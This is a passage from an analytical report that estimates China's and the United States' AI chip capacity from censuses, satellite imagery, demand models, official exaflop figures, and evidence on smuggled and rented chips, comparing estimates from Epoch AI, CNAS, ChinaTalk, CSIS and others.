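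Dividing the five American companies' 14 million H100e by the 1.8 million in China gives a ratio of about 8. Dividing by the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use gives 5, but that comparison counts some chips twice, because Oracle-owned chips that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents are in both totals. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's rental estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses in partnership with Oracle.

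### Looking for the data centres

Sales figures don't show where chips end up, but data centres can be located. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, made the first large public census of this kind. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and other public sources for systems that could train large models, and kept those that were at least 1% as fast as the world's fastest when they began operating. As of March 2025, the systems they had found totalled 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

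They estimate that this is 10–20% of the world's capacity, and that each country's true total is probably five to ten times higher. That would be 4.3 to 8.5 million H100e for the United States and 0.55 to 1.1 million for China.

Missing data centres would not affect the ratio if the census had found the same fraction of them in both countries. If it didn't, the correction is

true ratio = observed ratio × (coverage of China / coverage of the United States)

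The observed ratio of American to Chinese capacity is 850,000 to 110,000, or 7.7. If Pilz and colleagues found 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, both within their range, the true ratio would be 3.9. If the percentages were reversed, it would be over 15.

It's hard to say whether the census overstates or understates the American lead. It captured about half of Meta's computing power, none of Apple's, and few of Google's TPUs, which suggests that it missed a lot in the United States. Governments are more open about their systems than companies are, so the census would overstate the share of a country with more state-owned computing. A few large systems also account for much of the total. Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, almost a quarter of the American figure. Without it, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would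 drop from 7.7 to 5.9. The census also shows China's share of the world's AI supercomputing rising to 40% in early 2022 and then falling back to 15%, but Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether this happened or their coverage was too thin.

They still consider the country shares reliable because they could check them against other data. The ownership figures give a ratio of 8, which is close to theirs, but those figures are for a date nine months later and count chips by owner, so the match may be a coincidence.

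The American lead in the census also depends on the number format. It is 7.7 to 1 in H100e but only 4.8 to 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues calculated H100e by taking each chip's speed in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that can't use 8-bit numbers therefore counts for about half as many H100e as it would if both chips were compared at 16 bits. The published totals imply that the shorter formats made Chinese systems only about 15% faster and American ones 85% faster, so the Chinese systems probably contained many more of these older chips. The headline shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China use 16-bit speed, which is why they imply a ratio of 5 rather than 7.7.

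### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's more recent work covers fewer sites in much more detail. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity has to match the power it uses. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts find the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, measure them, and estimate how much power the site can use. They check the result against permits and company statements. The whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as the computers in it.

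For example, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that at Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch found four buildings with the dense cooling that AI chips need and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch judged that three were already running. The site's electrical substation and backup generators have similar capacities, at 304 and 230 megawatts.

Epoch AI also used the images to estimate when each building started operating. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, cars were parked outside and the fans were turning, which shows up in satellite images as coloured smears. Epoch's estimate for the site rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, when Building 5 started up.

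That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 by Epoch AI's estimate, or a little under 6% using Hardwareluxx's chip counts for Colossus 2. Epoch lists Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, as the world's largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e, so Horinger matched the American record about two years later.

Images show how much power a site can use but not which chips are using it. For Horinger, Epoch inferred about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs from its estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the district. Xataka cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's, so the same cooling towers at a site full of those chips would imply roughly 200,000 H100e. Nobody expects to find Nvidia chips in Huawei's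 own data centre, but not knowing the chip type could be a problem at a site that belongs to ByteDance or Alibaba. Since the chip mix at Horinger comes from the sales estimates, the site can't be used to confirm them, but it does show that Huawei has built room for chips on about the scale that Epoch supposes.

Estimating a total from individual sites is even riskier, as Epoch found with Amazon. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two campuses Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch first estimated the whole fleet at 2.5 million, based on these sites and assumptions about their share of it. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The count at the two campuses may have been right, but they held about three quarters of the chips, while Epoch's estimate had implied 40%. The overestimate was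 over 700,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch's entire count for Huawei. An analyst who extrapolated from Horinger to all of China would have less evidence than Epoch had for Amazon.

### Working back from use

In the demand half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates how many chips China's AI services would need, without using shipment data. He estimates that running models takes 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest part, 50,000 H100e, serves business customers who connect their own software to a model, and he bases that figure on American data. OpenAI reported that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would require 41,000 H100e if each processed 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino then adds a guess for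 OpenAI's competitors and assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total.

Other estimates rest on less evidence. He allows 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems such as those of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 45,000, the number he trusts least, for surveillance, military and industrial uses. He thinks 300 million casual users, each sending a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e between them.

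For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds half, because he suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their use. He then estimates how many runs and experiments each type of laboratory does and gets 298 million H100e-hours a year, equal to about 70 such runs. If training clusters work four months a year at 80% of capacity, this takes about 128,000 H100e.

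The remaining steps convert use into a stock:

chips installed for running models = 237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000

with training chips = 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

total stock = 558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 55% figure is the share of installed chips in use at any moment. The 20% figure is lower because it is the share in use of all the chips China has ever bought, including those in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation.

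Zakaria and Corvino say they compared notes only after finishing, and both were struck by how closely their results agreed.

Even so, the match is weak evidence. Corvino picked 20% from a range of 10–30%, which he based on conversations and commonly suggested figures. The stock would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so he could have matched almost any supply estimate ChinaTalk might have produced.

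The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. If only 20% of all chips are working at a given moment, the total should be the number of working chips divided by 0.20. About 271,000 chips are working on average, 237,000 running models and about 34,000 training them, so the total is about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's result.

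The higher figure could be right if the 20% is the share of chips that have ever entered service, but then four fifths of China's chips would be in boxes or in reserve. That would imply an average delay of nearly 18 months between purchase and use, even if China's stock had tripled in a year, as the world's did.

The two estimates don't cover the same chips either. Corvino describes his result as the chips China has bought, whereas more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total are rented. For chips inside China, the estimates are 2.8 million and 1.8 million, so they no longer agree.

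Corvino's floor of 558,000 H100e is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 20% figure. China could hardly run the services he describes with much less compute, unless his guesses about business and government use are far too high. Zakaria's count is well above that floor. ChinaTalk claims only to be accurate to within an order of magnitude.

### Published estimates side by side

Two more totals for China include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The Institute for Progress put the compute available to China in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including rented chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

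The table compares these estimates with the CSIS forecast. The 14 million for the United States, the scaled census figures, and Epoch's 2 million for China are calculated from the sources' percentages and ranges.

| Estimate | Date of count | Unit | United States | China | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, systems found | March 2025 | H100e | 850,000 | 110,000 | Known AI supercomputers, by location |
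| Pilz and colleagues, scaled for coverage | March 2025 | H100e | 4.3–8.5 million | 0.55–1.1 million | All AI supercomputers, assuming equal coverage |
| CSIS | End of 2025 (forecast) | Chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | Legal imports and Ascends; no smuggled or rented chips |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | H100e | about 14 million | | Five largest US cloud and internet companies only, wherever their chips are |
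| Epoch AI, smuggling study | End of 2025 | H100e | | about 2 million | Smuggled chips included |
| ChinaTalk, supply | About the end of 2025 | H100e | | 1.8 million, or 2.8 million with rented chips | Legal imports, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| ChinaTalk, demand | About the end of 2025 | H100e | | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) | Chips needed for estimated use, plus idle chips |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | October 2026 | H100e | | 4.6 million | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips |

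## China's official computing-power figures and targets

The Chinese government publishes its totals in exaflops rather than H100e. In April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is roughly the combined 16-bit speed of a thousand H100s. Comparing Zhang's figure with the independent counts requires knowing which machines the ministry includes and which number format it uses, and Chinese official sources give incomplete information on both.

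### What the ministries count

Chinese officials divide computing power into three classes. General computing is the work of ordinary servers, intelligent computing is that of AI chips, and supercomputing is that of large scientific machines. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under MIIT, gave the clearest account of its method in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). For servers and AI chips it calculated

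stock = sum over the last six years of (units shipped in the year × average speed of that year's units)

It used six years because servers usually last that long. For supercomputers it used the Top500 and a similar Chinese list. It left out personal computers, phones and small edge devices, and converted everything to FP32, a 32-bit format. On this basis China had 135 exaflops in 2020, with 77 from general computing, 56 from intelligent computing and 2 from supercomputing.

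The best-known target comes from the *Action Plan for High-Quality Development of Computing Infrastructure*, which six government bodies issued in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English. The plan adds up the same three classes but doesn't name a number format. It equates one exaflop with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 server processors. CAICT used the same equivalents, so the plan's figures are probably in FP32 too.

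Not all local governments follow that convention. Shenzhen's plan for 2025, which Shanghai Securities News printed, measures general computing in FP32, intelligent computing in FP16 and supercomputing in the 64-bit format FP64. A national total based on such plans would add figures that aren't comparable. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 67 in FP32, so the choice of format can change an H100's contribution to the total almost fifteenfold.

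A change of number format probably explains the jump in China's official figures for intelligent computing. MIIT counted 280 exaflops of computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later it counted 748 exaflops of intelligent computing, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). No country could install eight times as many AI chips in one quarter. The *2025 China AI Computing Power Development Assessment Report*, by the market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, had estimated 725 exaflops in FP16 for the end of 2024. The new official figure is about 3% higher, which suggests that MIIT had moved to FP16 and perhaps to a wider count of chips.

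The Digital China Summit also described the 748 exaflops as 35% of China's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,100 exaflops, with about 1,400 coming from everything except AI chips, up from 190 three months earlier. The 35% is more likely the 2023 plan's target share for 2025, applied to a figure from a different series.

### From exaflops to H100e

If the new figures are in FP16, Zhang's total converts as follows:

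1,882 exaflops = 1,882,000,000 TFLOPS

1,882,000,000 / 989 TFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

If MIIT had used the H100's FP32 speed, the result would be 28 million H100e, which is implausible because it exceeds Epoch's total for the world at the end of 2025. If it had used FP8, the divisor would be 1,979 and the result 950,000 H100e. FP8 is harder to rule out from the total alone, but it would fit less well with the IDC and Inspur estimate.

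The table converts the other official figures in the same way. The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and the year-end figure from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

| Date | Published by | Exaflops | H100e, if in FP16 | Independent estimate for chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MIIT | 748 | 760,000 | 0.55–1.1 million (Pilz and colleagues, scaled) |
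| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 800,000 | |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 1.8 million (ChinaTalk); about 2 million (Epoch AI) |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.9 million | |

The official and independent figures are close enough that neither looks badly wrong. ChinaTalk's count would be about 1.4 million without smuggled chips, so the official 1.6 million falls between its totals with and without them, but this doesn't show whether the government counts smuggled chips. The agreement is also slightly weaker evidence for both figures than it appears, because part of the reason for assuming FP16 is that it gives a sensible answer.

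The timing of the growth is harder to explain. The official total rose by 40 exaflops in the second quarter of 2025, then by 802 exaflops, or about 810,000 H100e, in the next six months. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 530,000 H100e in all of 2025. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers would add to that, but probably not enough to account for the rise. Some of it may come from buyers switching on chips they had bought earlier, or from officials counting more data centres.

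Analysts outside China have also compared figures in different number formats. CSIS compared the Chinese target of 300 exaflops with the 2.21 million H100s that it projected for five American laboratories at the end of 2024. It counted each H100 as 4 petaflops, for a total of 8,840 exaflops, or roughly 30 times the Chinese target. But 4 petaflops is the chip's sparse FP8 speed, while the Chinese target was probably in FP32 and covered mostly ordinary servers. In dense FP16, the American chips total about 2,200 exaflops, three times the 725 exaflops that IDC and Inspur estimated for China at the same date. Even this ratio understates the American lead, since it compares five laboratories with a whole country.

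### The "dark compute" claim

Two days after Zhang's figure appeared in the Chinese press, the South China Morning Post reported that some experts believed China had a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than public reports suggested. The Star reprinted the article as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The factor of 6,000 is the ratio of MIIT's 1,882 exaflops to the combined computing power of the Chinese machines on the Top500, which implies a total of about 0.3 exaflops for those machines.

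The Top500 ranks machines by a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which AI chips perform far more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). The Star's adjusted figure is 120 to 230 exaflops, equivalent to the unadjusted figure divided by 8 to 16. That cuts the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700.

The remaining gap exists mainly because owners choose whether to submit a machine to the Top500, and companies that rent out AI chips have little reason to run a scientific benchmark on them. The same comparison would also show a huge dark pool of unlisted computing power in the United States. The 14 million H100e that Epoch attributes to five American companies equal about 13,800 exaflops in FP16, over 7,000 times the speed of El Capitan, then the fastest machine on the list.

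China keeps some supercomputers off the Top500 list. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems. One of them may be the LineShine computer in Shenzhen, which entered the ranking in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops (Fortune, 2026). If the rest of the Chinese entries stayed the same, this machine cut the unadjusted ratio from 6,000 to about 750. Ten more machines of that size would provide 180 to 350 exaflops of AI computing at the same conversion rates, equal to 10–20% of the official total. That total, 1,882 exaflops, is public, since a vice-minister announced it at a press conference.

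### CAICT's comparison with the United States

CAICT's figures put China ahead of the United States in AI computing. For 2020, CAICT gave China 52% of the world's intelligent computing power and the United States 19%. When it included general computing and supercomputers, the United States was slightly ahead, 36% to 31%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a later CAICT white paper that gave China a 39% share of AI computing and the United States 31%. The census by Pilz and colleagues, by contrast, put China at 15% and the United States at 75%.

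The 2020 comparison, which implies that China had 56 exaflops of AI computing and the United States about 20, is difficult to believe. CAICT also estimated that Nvidia's chips had about 95% of China's market for AI servers, so an American company would have had to supply China with more AI compute than the whole United States had. One possible cause is that CAICT relied on shipments, which may miss chips that American companies such as Google design for their own data centres. The method is better suited to China, where almost all AI chips passed through the market. CAICT's comparison is therefore weak evidence about the gap, even though the FP16 totals for China seem reasonable.

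### Was the 2025 target met?

The 2023 action plan called for more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%. It set milestones of 220 exaflops for 2023 and 260 for 2024, with intelligent shares of 25% and 30%. China had 180 exaflops in 2022 and 197 by June 2023, according to *Green Plan to Boost Computing Power* (Zhong, 2023). At the end of 2024 it had 280 exaflops, 32% of it intelligent, which exceeded both milestones for that year.

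On the old definition, total capacity needed to grow by only 7% in 2025. It had been growing by about 30% a year, according to the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). China almost certainly met the target for total capacity, but it is less certain that it met the target for the AI share. If total capacity grew by 30% and intelligent computing by slightly over 40%, the share would have ended the year at almost exactly 35%.

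Under the new definition, China had passed its 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops before the year began. AI chips alone accounted for 748 exaflops in March 2025 and 1,590 in December, five times the target for all computing. The National Data Administration nevertheless repeated the target in its plan for 2025, as People's Daily (2025) reported that May. Two official series were evidently in use at once, and comparing the target from one with the result from the other greatly overstates China's success.

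The target was easy to meet on either basis. Going from 180 to 300 exaflops in three years requires growth of 19% a year, well below the actual rate. CSIS wondered whether Beijing had set the target low to avoid alarming Washington, but MIIT then publicised a number several times higher, which would be odd if the aim was concealment. A simpler explanation is that the ministry set a goal it was sure to meet.

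### The IDC and Inspur forecasts

The forecast of 46% annual growth to 2028 comes from IDC and Inspur, who used IDC's tracker of accelerated servers and the FP16 speed of the AI cards. They calculated the rate from 2023, so it includes their estimate of 74% growth in 2024. Their figures imply growth of about 40% a year from 2024 to 2028. The previous edition of their report forecast 33.9%.

The table shows both forecasts. The column for the earlier rate applies 33.9% growth to the 2023 figure of 417 exaflops, for illustration.

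| End of year | 2025 edition (exaflops) | At the previous edition's rate | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 (estimate) | 558 | |
| 2025 | 1,037 | 747 | 1,590 |
| 2026 | 1,460 | 1,000 | 1,882 by March |
| 2027 | 2,020 | 1,340 | |
| 2028 | 2,782 | 1,790 | |

Both forecasts were too low. The official figure for 2025 was 53% above the newer one, and by March 2026 China had passed the level forecast for the end of that year. At the earlier forecast's growth rate, it would not have reached 1,882 exaflops until after 2028. However, the official figures are claims from a different source than the forecasts. In June 2025 they were still about 9% below the path that IDC and Inspur had forecast, and the whole miss arose over the next six months, when the official total doubled. If officials widened their coverage in that period, the forecast was more accurate than it looks.

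The report underestimated growth in this case. Readers might have expected it to exaggerate, since Inspur sells AI servers and the report advises China to build AI computing centres somewhat ahead of demand.

China can also exceed a forecast without catching up. The official figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 is about 2.2 times IDC and Inspur's figure of 725 for the end of 2024, but Epoch estimates that the world's AI compute tripled over the same year.

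### Idle capacity

The official totals count all capacity, used or not. Low occupancy was already a concern in 2023, when the action plan told regions whose data centres had filled less than 50% of their racks to justify new projects more carefully. IDC and Inspur noted in 2025 that some AI computing centres were less busy than planned. CAICT's *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure Enablement* (2025) found that use varied widely between centres and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing improvement. None of these sources estimates what percentage of capacity is idle.

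At the same time, CAICT's *Research Report on the Development of the Computing Power Economy* (2025) described a market in which demand was outpacing supply. Shortages and idle chips can coexist because computing centres aren't interchangeable. CAICT estimates that training a large general model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips with exaflops of capacity, while a few hundred petaflops is enough for running or adapting models. In FP16, that is equivalent to a few hundred H100s. A city that builds a centre of this size can't help a laboratory train a leading model, and the chips sit unused if local companies don't need them. Centres with different makes of chip and slow links between them are also hard to combine, a problem CAICT raised again in its *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026).

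Beijing has a national platform that can direct work to spare capacity. By the end of 2025 it monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 exaflops, according to CCPIT. That is 7% of the official AI total, or about 110,000 of the 1.6 million H100e the state reported. The rest isn't necessarily idle, since Alibaba or ByteDance may be using all their own chips without offering them to the platform.

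## Estimating smuggled chips and rented foreign computing

No chipmaker, cloud company or government publishes a count of the chips smuggled into China or of the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e. Analysts estimate both by collecting the cases that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered and then guessing how much is missing from those cases.

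### Evidence of diverted chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a case that the news site The Information investigated. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips in place. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

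Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines evidence of smuggling from both outside and inside China. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and press investigations, covers chips that left the legal supply chain outside China. Resale evidence covers the market inside China, where reporters have interviewed sellers and seen sales contracts. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so both kinds of evidence should lead to roughly the same total.

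Epoch's diversion list for 2024 and 2025 has twelve cases. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Alleged smuggler | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", the broker in the Malaysian case | 2,400 | 2,400 |
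| Six smaller cases | about 5,800 | about 5,500 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute, and it is unclear in both cases how many chips reached China. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on. They specify only $510 million of servers that arrived in China, in April and May 2025, but allege that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

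The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the Singaporean company imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia could list at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for anything from none to all of the missing 50,000 having gone to China. Megaspeed has since lost its place at a Malaysian data centre owned by Bain Capital, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, but the eviction doesn't show where the chips are.

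Nvidia has responded to reports of smuggling by saying that its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade is "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Supermicro says it follows all US export rules. Grunewald and Fist don't accuse either company of taking part. They argue that US law gives exporters little reason to look closely, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a chipmaker can be sincere and still not know where its chips end up. Chinese officials object to the controls themselves. According to Epoch, selling the chips inside China isn't illegal, which is partly why reporters can find the sellers.

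### Correcting for cases nobody found

Getting from the alleged cases to a total takes two corrections:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and reached China / share of smuggling detected

Epoch runs this as a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. The midpoints of Epoch's assumptions give a rough version of the calculation. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips cuts the alleged compute from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes the allegations are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. Its median guess is that investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000 H100e. The full simulation has a median of about 530,000.

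The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints. The totals are rough calculations from Epoch's inputs.

| Assumption | Epoch's range | Smuggled H100e at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 10% to 80% | 1.5 million to 190,000 |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | none to 50,000 | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion | 500,000 to 720,000 |
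| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate far more than any other input. Varying it alone reproduces almost all of Epoch's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Epoch is inconsistent about the rate, giving 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. With a ceiling of 60%, the low end of the rough calculation would be about 255,000 H100e instead of 190,000.

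Epoch chose a 25% detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect because smugglers combine several tactics. That would favour a lower rate. But very large operations are presumably easier to notice than small ones, so the detected share of chips could be well above the detected share of smugglers.

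A detection rate of 25% implies about 460,000 undetected H100e, equal to around 190 orders the size of William's over two years, or more than four operations like Megaspeed's if all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch is almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but at its midpoint estimates this is true only if investigators have found less than about half of the smuggling. The diversion evidence can't show that they have found so little, so Epoch's confidence has to rest on the resale evidence.

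### Evidence from the Chinese market

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of banned Nvidia chips in China and made contact with 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a chip listing, so the listings imply roughly

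57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Few sellers said how much stock they had, and some listings were probably fake, so Grunewald and Fist treat the listings more as a sign that a market exists than as a measure of its size.

Epoch estimates the number of chips smuggled in a year by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each sells, then dividing by the share of smuggled chips that pass through vendors. For 2024 it uses CNAS's ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor, and assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give about 120,000 chips, or a little under 150,000 after dividing by 82%.

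Sales per vendor are the least certain input, with a range of almost sixty to one. If the simulation draws a separate random figure for each vendor, high and low sellers cancel out and the total looks more certain than it is, but if all vendors share one figure, the total varies too widely. Epoch compromises by applying a market-wide shock to every vendor and also varying each one individually.

The 2025 estimate is based on less evidence because fewer reporters counted sellers that year, and Epoch widened its range to 20 to 200 vendors. The best evidence covers April to July, when Washington had restricted Nvidia's H20 and Chinese buyers had lost their main legal supply. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in that period, which Epoch converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them, so Epoch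 raised its ceiling on sales per vendor for those months to allow for sellers of that size.

### The combined estimate

The resale model has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages its draws with those from the diversion model, giving the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of about 660,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

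The combined median is close to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging a typical draw from one with a very high draw from the other raises the result. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two models rarely produce very low estimates at the same time. Epoch notes both effects.

The narrowing is hard to justify, though, because averaging independent draws assumes that the two models err for unrelated reasons, and these models share sources. Five cases appear in both lists of evidence, and Supermicro servers appear in both the Financial Times investigation and the indictment. If Epoch had instead taken each draw from one model or the other, the median would lie between 530,000 and 700,000, the low end between 180,000 and 230,000, and the high end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. This would hardly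 change the central estimate but would make a low total more believable.

Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's compute at the median smuggling estimate, about a fifth at 290,000 H100e, and well over half at 1.6 million. These estimates don't include smuggled memory, which goes into chips made in China.

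### Earlier smuggling estimates

CNAS (2023) guessed in October of that year that smugglers would bring hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands, of controlled chips into China in 2023. For 2024, it saw a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort. By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, about eleven times that threshold, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The later figure is also an estimate, but by then reporters had described three transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which together come to about three quarters of 12,500.

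In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes for smuggling chips into China. In one, many small vendors buy chips through shell companies. In the other, between one and ten Asian cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sending 40–99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist were 95% confident that smugglers used the vendor route in 2024, but only 20% confident that they used the cloud route. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it is a cloud company of this kind, with 37% of its chips unaccounted for.

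Epoch's estimates are higher partly because they include more chips and partly because the chips are better. The table gives medians as Epoch converts them. The earlier estimates are from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025.

| Year | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

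For 2024, Epoch assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67%, with the rest mostly older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, which have more than twice the computing power of H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch's larger chip count explains slightly more than half of the difference in 2025, and its newer mix of chips explains the rest.

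All three medians are well within one another's ranges, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch took most of its vendor assumptions from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to news. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations became public.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Renting foreign chips was mostly legal until the US rule of November 2026, which came after every estimate here. Chinese companies that rented therefore had less to hide than smugglers, and some of their contracts are known. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. It also cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia. ByteDance reportedly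 uses B200s through a Malaysian provider, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. ByteDance also rents Nvidia chips from Oracle, according to a report by The Information relayed in TweakTown's *US rules allows Chinese firms to buy, rent NVIDIA AI GPUs*.

Other rentals are discovered by chance. Chip Briefing's *On remote access compute* describes how Reuters had to comb through Chinese procurement documents to find out that Shenzhen University was using A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud.

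*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The low figure comes from what reporters and companies have disclosed. The Tencent and INF Tech deals amount to only about 40,000–43,000 H100e, counting each chip as 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, so most of the low figure must come from larger projects.

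King gets the high figure by subtraction:

- Epoch's total for AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e.
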